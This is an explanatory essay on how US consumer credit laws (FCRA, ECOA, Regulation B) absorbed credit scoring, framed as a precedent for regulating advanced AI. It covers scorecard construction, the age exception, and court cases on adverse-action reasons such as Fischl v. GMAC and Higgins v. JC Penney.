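# How old consumer statutes absorbed credit scoring, and what that predicts about regulating advanced AI

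## What is a credit score, and which laws did it meet?

A credit score is a number, computed from data about a person, that ranks how likely they are to repay a loan. American lenders began using scores in the late 1950s, first for small instalment loans and shop accounts, later for credit cards and eventually for mortgages. The Congressional Research Service, in *Credit Scores*, cites an estimate that scores are a determining factor in 90 percent of US consumer credit decisions.

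Between 1968 and 1976 Congress passed a group of laws on lending and credit records, written mostly in general terms. Lenders must not discriminate, credit bureaus must take care over accuracy, and lenders must notify applicants they refuse. Regulators and courts then spent decades working out what such duties meant for credit scoring, which began as a table of points simple enough for a shop clerk to use. Absorption is this process of fitting a new technology into a statute already in force. The same problem has come up again because these statutes, and others just as general, now apply to uses of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Credit scoring is a long and well-documented precedent.

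### How a scorecard works

Before credit scoring, a loan officer decided by reading the application and perhaps a report bought from a credit bureau, a firm that collects people's credit records and sells reports on them. Lenders and regulators call this way of deciding a judgmental system. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes many such systems as a row of hurdles, in which an applicant who failed one test, such as a limit on debt relative to income, could lose the loan before anyone looked at the rest.

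A scorecard assigns points to each answer or record, and the lender compares the total with a cutoff. The card below is invented and has a cutoff of 80. It is shorter than a real one, which typically has eight to fifteen items, according to the Board.

| Item | Most points | Middle | Fewest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Clean: 50 | One late payment: 30 | Default: 0 |
| Bank accounts | Checking and savings: 25 | Savings only: 10 | None: 0 |
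| Years in job | Five or more: 20 | One to four: 12 | Under one: 5 |
| Years at address | Five or more: 15 | One to four: 9 | Under one: 4 |

An applicant with a clean payment record, a savings account only, a new job and two years at the same address gets 50, 10, 5 and 9 points, for a total of 74, and the lender refuses the loan. With one full year in the job, the applicant would have scored 81 and been approved. Someone with a late payment on file but both kinds of account, a long-held job and a long-held address scores 90 and passes comfortably, because strength on one item makes up for weakness on another. Strength on other items can't make up for a default on this card, since even the best answers everywhere else leave the applicant at 60.

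To set the points, a model builder takes a sample of the lender's old accounts, with what the lender knew when each person applied and what happened afterwards, and sorts them into "good" and "bad". *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the 2007 examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, puts a normal sample at no fewer than 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applications. What counts as "bad" is a judgment, and although 90 days late is a common threshold, lenders have used others. Someone also has to guess how the rejected applicants would have repaid, which the trade calls reject inference.

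The builder then estimates how much each answer separates good accounts from bad while holding the other answers fixed. If *p* is the chance that an account turns out good, the usual model, a logistic regression, has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

where *a* is a constant and each *w* is the weight of the answer that the applicant gave on one item. Multiply the weights by a convenient number, round them, and they become points. Because the left side is a logarithm, adding points multiplies the odds. Suppose that on the invented card every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and that accounts scoring 80 have yielded 20 good ones for each bad one. The applicant with 74 then belongs to a group with about 16 good accounts for each bad one. Some 94 in 100 of them would have repaid, against 95 in 100 at the cutoff.

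So a cutoff turns away many people who would have paid, as both critics and sellers of scoring accept. In the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), the fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford argued that most applicants below the cutoffs then in use for prime loans would not default. Peter McCorkell, general counsel of the scoring company Fair, Isaac, conceded that scoring rejects many good borrowers, but held that human judgment does worse. He said scoring could either cut delinquencies or raise approvals by 20 to 30 percent. Bradford objected that one of the company's comparisons used lenders who already wanted to replace their judgmental systems, which would make scoring look better.

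Before a lender uses a card, the builder tests it on accounts held out of the original sample. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap at any score between the share of bad accounts and the share of good accounts that fall below that score. It runs from 0 for a useless card to 100 for a perfect one. The cutoff is a business decision. A lender that wants growth can lower it and accept more losses without changing the points.

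Staff can also override the score by deciding against it. Lending to the applicant with 74 points would be a low-side override, and refusing the one with 90 would be a high-side override. The FDIC warns its examiners that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 1997), which supervises national banks, listed excessive overrides among the misuses its examiners had found. Overrides also matter legally, because they bring individual judgment, and any bias in it, back into a process that otherwise treats the same answers the same way.

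### Application, custom and bureau scores

Lenders sort scores in more than one way, and the labels overlap. An application score uses what the applicant wrote on the form. A custom score comes from a model built on one lender's past accounts. The invented card could produce scores that are both, as most early commercial cards did.

A bureau score uses only the records of a credit bureau, and its model is based on a large sample of people who borrowed from many lenders. Any lender can buy the score. The best known, the FICO score, is named after the company Fair, Isaac and usually ranges from 300 to 850. The company told the Federal Reserve Board that payment history contributes about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy, the amount of debt 30, the length of the credit history 15, and the types of credit in use and the search for new credit 10 each.

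Of the four items on the invented card, only the payment record would count toward an ordinary credit bureau score. Bureau files list loans, collections, court records and lenders' inquiries. The score does not use savings, a job or a settled address. A person who has never borrowed may have no score.

Generality also reduces accuracy. A bureau score usually ranks people correctly by risk, but the loss rate at a given score differs from bank to bank. In an FDIC example, the bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a particular score, but the bank has five in 20. A custom model fits its lender better but draws more scrutiny. Bhide (2017) reports that, under FDIC guidance, examiners need no further information about a generic score, whereas a custom model can raise fairness problems because the lender may have included forbidden variables or variables correlated with them.

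### From Durand's study to the mortgage market

Scholars usually date the statistical study of consumer credit to 1941, when the economist David Durand published a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The study covered about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders, including banks, personal finance companies and firms that financed cars and appliances (Durand 1941, *Scope and Purpose of the Study*). Durand found that bank accounts and long job tenure were much more common among borrowers with good loans than among those with bad ones. Long residence at the same address was also associated with good loans, but less strongly. Income showed no relation to risk in most of the cash-loan samples. Women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives.

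Durand's study thus already included three of the four items on the invented card. Lenders said the fourth, the payment record, was among the things they cared about most, but Durand could not get usable data on it. The study combined its factors into formulas, which Durand (1941, *Summary of Findings*) thought would interest students of statistics more than practical lenders. One reason was that the samples held only people whom lenders had already accepted, so a formula could help weed out more applicants but was of little use for judging those turned away, a gap that reject inference now tries to fill.

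Some firms scored by hand in the following years. The mail-order house Spiegel's is said to have had a system in the 1950s that ran on punch cards and 42-pound calculators. But the commercial product came from Fair, Isaac, founded in California in 1956 by William Fair and Earl Isaac, engineers in civilian "operations research". *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon 2007) reconstructs the firm's history from company records and interviews with former staff. According to the company's story, the founders wrote to fifty large lenders to offer their method and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. In 1958 they delivered the first commercial scorecards, one for customers in the city and one for the rest of the state. The clerks who would use them had no calculators, and adding was easier than multiplying, so the designers gave them a printed card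 that required only addition.

To make a scorecard, analysts travelled to loan offices and photographed paper files page by page. Women working at home for a few cents a file converted the handwriting into codes for punch cards. A scorecard cost around $32,000 to develop, and the company considered it valid only for the lender whose files were used to build it.

Some early systems were less statistical. Reichert, Cho and Wagner, in *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*, a 1981 Chicago Fed working paper, write that lenders often attached arbitrary points to a profile of the good customer. Kiviat (2019) notes that firms gave points for occupation, marital status, race and neighborhood, and that designers chose some characteristics as signs of moral fiber. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers scored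 their applicants. Retailers tailored their models the most. Reichert and colleagues report that Sears had roughly 1,800 models, one for each of two charge-card plans at each of some 900 stores.

Credit bureaus became involved in scoring late. Fair, Isaac at first sold its scorecards partly as a way for lenders to avoid paying two or three dollars for a credit report. In the late 1970s, at a client's suggestion, it built scorecards from bureau reports alone, which banks used to choose whom to mail credit card offers. Meanwhile the bureaus were computerizing their files and merging, from five large ones at the end of the 1970s to three a decade later. These changes made it practical to run one general model inside each bureau and sell the scores one at a time.

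The Federal Reserve Board dates the first two widely available scores of this sort to 1987, one of them from Fair, Isaac. The company, now called FICO, says that it launched the FICO score in 1989, that all three bureaus offered it in 1991, and that it was not the first such score. Its advantage was a common design that made the same number mean about the same risk at every bureau, so lenders could switch between bureaus freely. Poon points out that a custom score existed at one lender, at the moment of application, and measured a person against that lender's past customers, whereas a bureau score is available to every lender at once and came to be treated as a property of the person.

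Mortgage lenders did not adopt credit scoring until about 1995, probably because few home loans went bad and building a scorecard requires data on bad accounts. That year Freddie Mac, one of the two federally chartered companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced its automated system for judging loans. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* says that Freddie Mac and its counterpart, Fannie Mae, decided in 1995 to require a FICO score for every application. The Federal Reserve Board says only that the two recommended scores in the mid-1990s. The Board's wording is safer, though a recommendation may have had nearly the same effect as a requirement on lenders that hoped to sell loans to the two companies.

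### The four laws

Credit scoring is older than the laws that came to govern it. When Congress regulated credit bureaus in 1970, lenders had been buying scorecards for twelve years, and Durand's study was almost thirty years old. Scoring changed in the following decades by spreading from finance companies to nearly all consumer lending, and by drawing on bureau data instead of each lender's own files.

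The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs credit bureaus, which the statute calls consumer reporting agencies, and the firms that use their reports. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Case Study*, trace the bureaus to the nineteenth century, when they collected gossip about the well-to-do, often from servants; by the 1960s large computers had made files on everyone feasible. The Act limits who may obtain a report and for what purpose. It requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and gives people the right to see their files and dispute errors. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must tell the applicant and name the bureau. Since 1996 the Act has also put duties on the firms that supply the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which opened in 2011, share most of the enforcement with bank regulators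 and the states, and consumers can sue. A lender's record of its own dealings with a customer does not count as a consumer report, so a scorecard that used only the lender's files and an application form stood largely outside the Act. The economist Robert Avery argues in *Lessons From The Past* (2021) that the Act also strengthened the bureaus. Its limits on who could buy reports made buyers and suppliers of data largely the same firms, he argues, which gave bureaus leverage over them and everyone a reason to keep the data clean.

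The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) first banned lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The ban covers every stage of a loan and every kind of credit. It can forbid lenders from using a factor that predicts repayment well. Durand had found women to be better risks, but a lender may not award points for being a woman or for being a man. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rules under the Act, known as Regulation B, which also define when a scoring system counts as statistically sound. The CFPB took over most of the rule-writing in 2011. Bank regulators, the CFPB and the FTC enforce the Act against the lenders each oversees. The Justice Department can sue over a pattern of discrimination, and applicants can sue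 for themselves.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, so mortgage lenders must comply with both it and ECOA. It covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and families with children but, unlike ECOA, not age or marital status. The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigates complaints, the Justice Department brings cases, and private parties can sue. The Act had little to do with scorecards for its first quarter-century because mortgage lenders hardly used them.

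Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the one law here that predates credit scoring. The Act dates from 1914, and Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and unfair if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no greater benefit outweighs. The ban does not mention credit, but it binds most businesses, including credit bureaus and scoring companies. The FTC enforces it except against banks, whose own regulators hold them to the same standard. Consumers cannot sue under it.

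## How did a discrimination law come to define a sound scoring system?

Most of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is technology-neutral, meaning it regulates what lenders do without naming the technology they use. A lender may not discriminate, whether a loan officer or a table of points makes the decision. The 1976 amendments depart from this in one place. Congress banned discrimination by age but let lenders keep using age in a statistically sound scoring system. It told the Federal Reserve Board to define what made a system sound.

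### The age exception

The White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) contains the papers sent to President Ford with the bill, including committee reports from both houses. The House committee had heard about lenders who cut people off at around 65. One bank made customers with overdraft accounts agree to write no checks after the age of 64. Yet older customers repaid well. The retailer Montgomery Ward wrote off 3.98 percent a year of the balances owed by customers aged 18 to 24, and 1.11 percent of those owed by customers aged 65 and over. The House bill let lenders consider age only in the applicant's favor, except to check that the applicant was old enough to sign a contract.

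Lenders told the Senate committee that age was one of the best predictors among the eight to twelve items on a typical scorecard. If the old are good risks, as the Montgomery Ward table suggests, then the young are poorer ones, and a flat ban on using age would remove a useful item. Lenders had not always favored formal criteria. Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* quotes an industry representative who warned Congress in 1974 that formalization would freeze lending criteria "into established molds". A year later, creditors asked Congress to protect their scoring systems.

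The senators disagreed about credit scoring. Some thought it inherently discriminatory, because it "saddled each applicant with the statistical characteristics of similar prior applicants". The majority answered that a carefully built system was fairer than the impressions of individual loan officers, and noted that lenders who used scoring had not drawn serious complaints. The Senate's bill allowed lenders to score both age and income from public assistance if the system rested on sound statistics. A scorecard that only turned the opinions of a lender's loan officers into numbers would not qualify.

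The final bill was a compromise. Lenders could score age but not public assistance income, and they could not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. The scoring system had to be "demonstrably and statistically sound in accordance with regulations of the Board". The budget office told Ford that such systems would be subject to the Board's approval. That was at best a loose reading, since the negotiators from the two houses had written that they did not intend the Board to approve each system. Ford's staff wrote about the Arab boycott of Israel in their notes on the signing statement, and the statement they drafted mentions neither age nor scoring.

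The rule on negative values is stricter than it sounds because it requires two comparisons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) defines "elderly" as 62 or older and says the elderly must be treated no worse than the lender's own experience warrants, and no worse than the younger age group that the lender favors most. Suppose a lender adds an age item to the invented card of the previous section and gives its best younger group, people aged 50 to 61, 20 points. It must then give people 62 or older at least 20 points, even if its data suggest 15, and if its data suggest 25, it must give them 25. An applicant of 22 has no such protection and may get no points for age. Rona-Tas credits the lobbying power of the retired. That may be part of the reason, but the House committee also had figures showing that the elderly were good customers.

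### The four conditions

The ban on age discrimination took effect a year after the amendments passed, so the Board had a year to write its rules. Regulation B now defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", based on key facts about the person and the transaction. A system must meet four conditions to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound".

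A scoring system's data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied "within a reasonable preceding period of time". The regulation doesn't specify a number of years, a sample size or what counts as a bad account. It also requires data on applicants, not just borrowers, so the builder has to use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. Rona-Tas reports several attempts to make this reliable but no real solution. Lending to everyone for a while would not solve the problem either, because people who apply expecting no screening differ from those who expect it.

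The lender must build the system to judge creditworthiness in line with its "legitimate business interests", which include holding down bad debts and operating costs. The lender can therefore decide what to predict. It might want to predict profit instead of repayment, and the two can conflict, since a card customer who pays in full every month is reliable but earns the bank no interest. Nearly all lenders chose to predict missed payments.

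The third condition is that the builder used "accepted statistical principles and methodology" to develop the system and to validate it, meaning to check that it works. The definition names no method and sets no minimum for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic or any other measure of accuracy. When Rona-Tas ran three common techniques on the same British loan data, two of them classified the same number of people correctly, but not all the same people. All three agreed on only 63 percent of cases, and in a fifth of those they were all wrong. A lender could defend any of the three as standard practice, and its choice would decide whether some applicants got a loan.

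Finally, the lender must revalidate the system "periodically" and adjust it as necessary to keep its predictive ability. The regulation sets no interval for revalidation.

Congress had expected the statistics to rest on each lender's own customers, but Regulation B also lets a lender buy a system, or build one from other lenders' data, as long as it validates the system on its own accounts once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it is no longer a sound system "for that creditor", though it may remain one for another lender. Without this provision, a new lender, or one buying a score built on many lenders' accounts, probably could not have scored age at all.

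A lender can start using a scoring system without outside review, because the definition doesn't require it to file the scorecard or ask permission. Bank regulators may review the system later in routine examinations. The Federal Reserve (2010) told a House subcommittee that its examiners review scoring systems for both fair lending and the safety of the bank. An applicant who sues may also get to see the scorecard, because the 1976 amendments expressly left a lender's credit standards open to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

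### An optional standard

A lender that leaves age off its card can ignore all four conditions. The Federal Reserve staff explain in their official commentary on Regulation B that the criteria determine when a credit system may use age as a predictor. BankersOnline, answering a question from the trade in *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, says they have "one purpose only". Any system that fails the test, or is never put to it, is a judgmental system. "Judgmental" therefore has a wider meaning in the regulation than it does among lenders. A clerk could apply the invented card without exercising any judgment, but it is legally a judgmental system because it has no age item.

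BankersOnline's *What's The Score On Credit Scoring* (1996) advised banks that a system that does not consider age need not be statistically sound, use empirical data or undergo validation. At least under this regulation, then, only a lender that scores age must be able to show that its scorecard works. Dropping age probably reduces accuracy only a little, because years in a job and years at an address tend to rise with age, and a card that includes them already picks up part of what age would add.

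In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", meaning something with a demonstrable relationship to repayment. The Senate committee gave the example of an applicant close to retirement, whose income might fall. It thought a lender could reasonably refuse an elderly buyer a condominium loan with 5 percent down if the loan's term exceeded the buyer's life expectancy and the resale value was doubtful. But it thought the same buyer should get a $10,000 home improvement loan secured by a $50,000 site.

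This arrangement makes sense for a discrimination law, since a lender had to meet the definition only if it wanted the exception. It is odd as quality control for scoring, because a lender with a careless scorecard that leaves out age has fewer duties than one with a careful scorecard that includes it.

Lenders had other reasons to keep their scorecards sound, the obvious one being to limit losses. Marron (2007), in *Lending by numbers*, argues that the Act also gave scoring official recognition as an objective method, and that lenders adopted it partly as a defense against discrimination suits. Rona-Tas's claim that the regulation made banks "litigation-proof" if their systems met the definition is too strong. Bias can still return through overrides, and the Board's staff warned that neutral items on a sound scorecard remain open to challenge under the effects test, by which a neutral practice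 can be unlawful because of the burden it puts on a protected group.

### Repairs

The definition left practical questions that the Federal Reserve Board was slow to take up. Its *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979), on how the antidiscrimination rules applied to scoring, came two years after the age ban took effect. Lenders waited longer for guidance on revalidation. When the Board proposed new commentary in January 1996, twenty years after the amendments, BankersOnline's *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed* noted that the Board had so far set no specific criteria for revalidation and had left its frequency to the industry.

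A scorecard becomes less accurate over time because its points come from old accounts, while applicants and the economy change. Statisticians call this population drift. The commentary offers two ways to detect it. A lender can compute the delinquency rate in each band of scores. If accounts scoring 80 on the invented card used to include 20 good ones for each bad one and now include 10, the relationship between score and risk has changed. The lender can also compare recent applicants with the population on which it validated the card, without waiting for loans to go bad. If the card no longer predicts risk soundly, the lender must adjust it. The staff set no interval for revalidation. They require it often enough to meet "recognized professional statistical standards", which in effect leaves the timing to the statistical profession.

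The other repair dealt with a design that Congress had not considered. Instead of giving points for age, some builders made separate scorecards for different age groups, because the same fact can mean different things at different ages. BankersOnline gave the example of recent job changes, which may be a good sign in a young applicant and a bad one in somebody over 40. Age decides which card applies, even if no card includes age as an item. If a 65-year-old gets fewer points than a 25-year-old would for the same short time in a job, has the system assigned a negative value to age?

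The Board first proposed that lenders rescore every elderly applicant on the cards for all the other age groups and lend to anyone who passed on any of them. Compliance Action's *Reg B* (1996) reported in October that the final version replaced this with a rule about how the cards are designed. A lender may split its cards by age if the card that covers people 62 and over also covers most of the population the lender scores. It may have a special card for the young, whose credit records are short, but not one for a narrow age band that includes the elderly. This rule is much easier to apply, and it stops lenders from singling out older applicants. But it protects the elderly less than the proposal would have, since a 65-year-old who fails on the main card might have passed on the card for the young.

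The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the rules under a new number, and the definition of a scoring system is still in them.

### Is correlation enough?

Under the four conditions, a scorecard is sound if it predicts. They don't require the builder to explain why an item predicts, and critics attacked this early. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, Capon (1978) argued that point systems might be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Capon made a fuller attack in 1982 on what Marron quotes as "brute-force empiricism", arguing that lenders should use only items that help to explain repayment, and that treating people based on a correlation went against traditions of individual responsibility and due process. The dissenting senators had made much the same complaint in 1976.

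A 1982 article described a scoring system that used the first letter of the applicant's last name. If that letter separated good accounts from bad in a proper sample, and continued to do so, nothing in the four conditions seems to exclude it. Sovern cites the article from a law casebook in *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?*, having remembered it when reading about start-up lenders that looked at whether applicants filled in forms entirely in capital letters.

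Bill Fair of Fair, Isaac held the opposite view. According to Rona-Tas, he told a congressional hearing in 1979 that lenders should be free to use any item that improved prediction, including race and religion, because better prediction would make loans cheaper. Congress had already refused to go that far. It had banned a list of items but allowed lenders to use others, such as the first letter of a surname, if they improved prediction.

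The industry more often replied that scoring should be compared with the alternative, a loan officer's judgment. Two applicants with the same answers get the same points, whichever clerk adds them up. A regulator can check a scorecard for forbidden items, but nobody can check a loan officer's mind that way. Advocates added that loan officers are too pessimistic, because their superiors notice the bad loans they make but never the good ones they turn down.

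The claim of consistency is strong, but the evidence on accuracy was thinner than the industry's confidence suggested. Chandler and Coffman, whose 1979 article later writers often cite for the superiority of scoring, conceded that no study had compared how well scoring and human judgment predicted creditworthiness. Some studies found that loans tended to go bad when staff overrode the score to approve them. Rona-Tas objects that these studies compared such loans with the average loan instead of those just above the cutoff, and ignored cases in which staff were stricter than the score. Research on prediction in general favors the industry. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that mechanical methods did better than human judges in up to half of them, and humans did better in at most one in seven. But only five of the studies concerned economic matters, and the model did better by more than a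 small margin in just two of those.

Even if scoring wins that comparison, Capon's objection still stands. Consistency is a virtue in how a lender applies the items, but Capon objected to the choice of items. A card that awards points for the first letter of a person's name will do so with perfect consistency. BankersOnline's 1996 advice to bankers raised a related doubt, that the fairness of a card built on a bank's old approvals and denials may depend on how fair those decisions were.

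Another provision, which requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, did affect the choice. Marron argues that a lender therefore cannot rest a refusal on a bare correlation and has to explain it in terms the applicant can understand.

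## How can a point system give "specific reasons"?

Marron's account of the duty to give reasons goes a little further than the rule does. A lender has to name the factors behind a refusal, but it doesn't have to explain why they matter. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. So a lender that awarded points for the first letter of a surname could keep the item, but it would have to tell refused applicants about it in writing. Few lenders would want to do that, which is probably how the duty influenced what went onto scorecards.

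The duty to give specific reasons dates from the 1976 amendments to ECOA, which give a lender 30 days to answer a completed application. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice. The notice either states specific reasons in writing or tells the applicant how to ask for them within 60 days. Lenders with fewer than 150 applications a year may give their reasons orally.

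The Senate committee gave two purposes for this. Lenders who knew they must explain their decisions would hesitate to discriminate. Refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", and could then improve it or correct a mistake in the lender's information. The committee had in mind reasons such as a short time in the area, a recent change of job or too much debt.

To deter discrimination, a letter has to give the real reason, because a lender that can write down any plausible reason can hide what it did. To teach applicants, it has to give a reason they can use, and a true reason may still leave them with no idea what to do next.

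Scorecards made both harder. A loan officer who refused someone for too much debt could give the debt as the reason. The applicant with 74 points on the invented card failed no single test and fell short only on the total. Under Regulation B, it is insufficient to tell this applicant that the score was too low or that the refusal was based on the lender's "internal standards or policies".

### The Board's checklist

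Small lenders had trouble designing their own paperwork, so in its proposal for the new rules the Federal Reserve (1976) offered model application forms and promised that lenders who used them would be in compliance. The final rules, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1977), took effect on March 23, 1977, and included a sample form for refusals. The form listed 19 reasons to tick, among them "length of employment", "insufficient credit references" and "bankruptcy", plus a blank line for anything else. A lender that completed it had met its duty, and ECOA protects lenders that follow the Federal Reserve's rules in good faith.

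The form was better suited to loan officers than to scorecards. Payment record, years in job and years at address on the invented card each have a matching box on the form, but bank accounts do not. A clerk who wanted to tick a box for bank accounts would probably have chosen "insufficient credit references", although the card has no item for references.

Complaints about lenders' letters reached the courts almost at once. Kathleen Carroll, a single working woman, applied for an Exxon credit card in August 1976, seven months before the revised rules took effect. Exxon refused without giving a reason, so she wrote back to ask for one. It turned out that a credit bureau had been unable to supply enough information about her. In *Carroll v. Exxon Co., USA* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana applied the FCRA's duty to name the bureau, even though the bureau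 had reported nothing bad. Later courts also cited the case when discussing reasons that were too vague.

A 1979 suit against Montgomery Ward challenged the checklist itself. Ward was the retailer whose loss figures the House committee had studied three years earlier. The FTC developed the case. According to the Justice Department (1980), the complaint alleged that Ward had given refused applicants inaccurate and misleading reasons, including factors it had not considered. Ward accepted a consent judgment, a court order on agreed terms, that barred it from telling people they had "insufficient credit references" without saying how they were insufficient. That phrase was on the Board's form, so a lender that copied it word for word could still face action from the FTC and the Justice Department.

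Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, explained that applicants disliked the phrase because it made them ask what would be "sufficient," and the letter didn't tell them.

The Federal Reserve published *Board seeks public comment on two interpretations of Regulation B* on August 21, 1980. One of them dealt with reasons for adverse action. In October the Board extended the comment period. The interpretation on reasons took effect on April 1, 1983, six years after the duty to give reasons did.

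The Board settled most of the questions the Ward case had raised. The duty to give specific reasons applies equally to judgmental systems and scoring systems. Reasons must relate to factors "actually scored or considered by the creditor". The sample form is only an illustration, and a lender may not tick the closest box if it is wrong. For example, a lender that looks at bank references and ignores finance companies should write "insufficient bank references" rather than a broader phrase. The Board then added that lenders "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". They could write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Board had moved close to the FTC's position on accuracy, but it gave lenders considerable discretion over how much to explain.

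### One rule, two readings

Within three months, a federal appeals court applied the new interpretation to a letter sent in 1980. Terry Fischl, who was 27 and earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs, had asked for $12,000 to buy a BMW. GMAC, the finance company of General Motors, used a judgmental system. Its credit supervisor thought Fischl's credit history was too short and saw no record of monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC's form letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC also marked "disclosure inapplicable" in the section on outside information, though its staff had bought a credit bureau report. The report listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one and a good account at Sears as an inquiry. Shortly afterwards, a bank lent Fischl the same sum at a lower rate than GMAC's.

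In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), GMAC had denied Fischl credit on the ground that "credit references are insufficient." The trial court found for GMAC because the Federal Reserve Board's form used nearly the same phrase, "insufficient credit references." The Fifth Circuit reversed. Its argument that the Board's phrase suggests too few references, while GMAC's suggests that something is wrong with them, is thin. Its other reasons are stronger. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not tell from it what to improve, correct the errors in his credit report, or judge whether GMAC had discriminated. The court also cited with approval the view of the FTC and the Justice Department that such general terms are unacceptable unless the lender explains how the references fell short.

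Sara Higgins applied for a J.C. Penney credit card in September 1984. Penney, which scored its applicants, refused her. When she asked why, it wrote that her score was too low and that three factors had hurt it most: "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She wrote twice more and got the same form letter both times. Like the applicant on the invented card, Higgins had a savings account and no checking account, and Penney's system gave more points for a checking account. Her lawyer argued that she could not have known this.

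In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), Judge Limbaugh of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled for Penney on what he twice called a close question. He wrote that Penney's reasons, taken on their own, were arguably not informative enough to satisfy Congress's intent. But Congress had told the Board to write the rules, and the Board's list contained reasons just as general. The Board had also expressly excused lenders from describing how or why a factor counted. Without those regulations, "to which the Court must give deference", the court "would probably find" that Penney had broken the law. Higgins had to deduce some of the explanation, but she knew she had only a savings account, and the letter pointed her to it.

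The courts disagree on whether a lender must explain its reasons. In *Fischl*, the Fifth Circuit quoted the Board's sentence about "how or why" in full and then endorsed the two agencies' demand for the kind of explanation that the sentence makes unnecessary. The Missouri court, which sits in another circuit and so wasn't bound by *Fischl*, called this a direct contradiction and declined to follow it. It also declined to follow a 1979 Georgia decision that had found "type of bank references" too vague, because that opinion contained no analysis.

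Both courts thought they were respecting the Board. Judges then gave considerable weight to an agency's reading of a statute it administered, a practice the Supreme Court cut back sharply in 2024. The Fifth Circuit treated the Board's interpretation as a rational guide to be read alongside the purposes of the Act, while the Missouri court treated it as decisive. Judge Limbaugh's remark about what the court would otherwise have decided shows that an applicant's right to a useful explanation depended on a sentence the Board had written six years after the duty began.

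The results are easier to reconcile than the opinions. GMAC's phrase concealed its actual reasons, which were the length of Fischl's credit history and the size of the payments, while Penney named items it had scored. If the stated reasons only have to match the factors the lender used, GMAC loses and Penney wins. The cases left open whether a true reason must also be helpful, and Judge Limbaugh was uncomfortable enough about this to suggest that Penney change its practices. The FTC later alleged that Penney had sometimes failed even the easier test, giving some refused applicants no reasons and others the wrong ones. Under a proposed settlement, Penney was to pay a civil penalty and send out the correct reasons.

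### Which items does the lender name?

Penney's letter named three items from a longer scorecard. To choose which items to name, a lender has to rank them, and the official commentary accepts more than one way of doing so. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, or with the average for all applicants, and name the items with the largest shortfalls. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

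Here is the refused applicant on the invented card under both methods, with made-up averages.

| Item | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 40 | none | 35 | none |
| Bank accounts | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Years in job | 5 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Years at address | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

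The applicant's main problem is a new job if the lender compares them with people who barely passed, but the lack of a checking account if it compares them with everybody who applied. The person, the scorecard and the score are the same in both cases, and the lender can defend either letter. If it compared the applicant with the best possible answers, which isn't one of the commentary's examples, the two items would tie at 15 points each.

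The disagreement matters less if the lender names more than one item. Here a letter with two reasons would list the same two whichever average the lender used. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013), by an examiner at the Minneapolis Fed, advises lenders to disclose up to four principal reasons, since more are unlikely to help. Ammermann also reports that violations often involve statements of reasons that are inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing. By 2013, a lender that relied on a credit score also had to disclose the score and the key factors behind it, but those factors don't replace the reasons that ECOA requires.

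Neither average shows what would have changed the decision. The applicant needed six more points to reach the cutoff. A full year in the job would have added seven. A checking account would have added 15, and the applicant could open one that week. Three more years at the same address would have added six, but both methods put address last and a sensible lender would leave it out of the letter. "Bank accounts" is a much better reason for the committee's teaching purpose, but the rules allow a lender to name only the job, which would leave the applicant waiting to complete a full year there.

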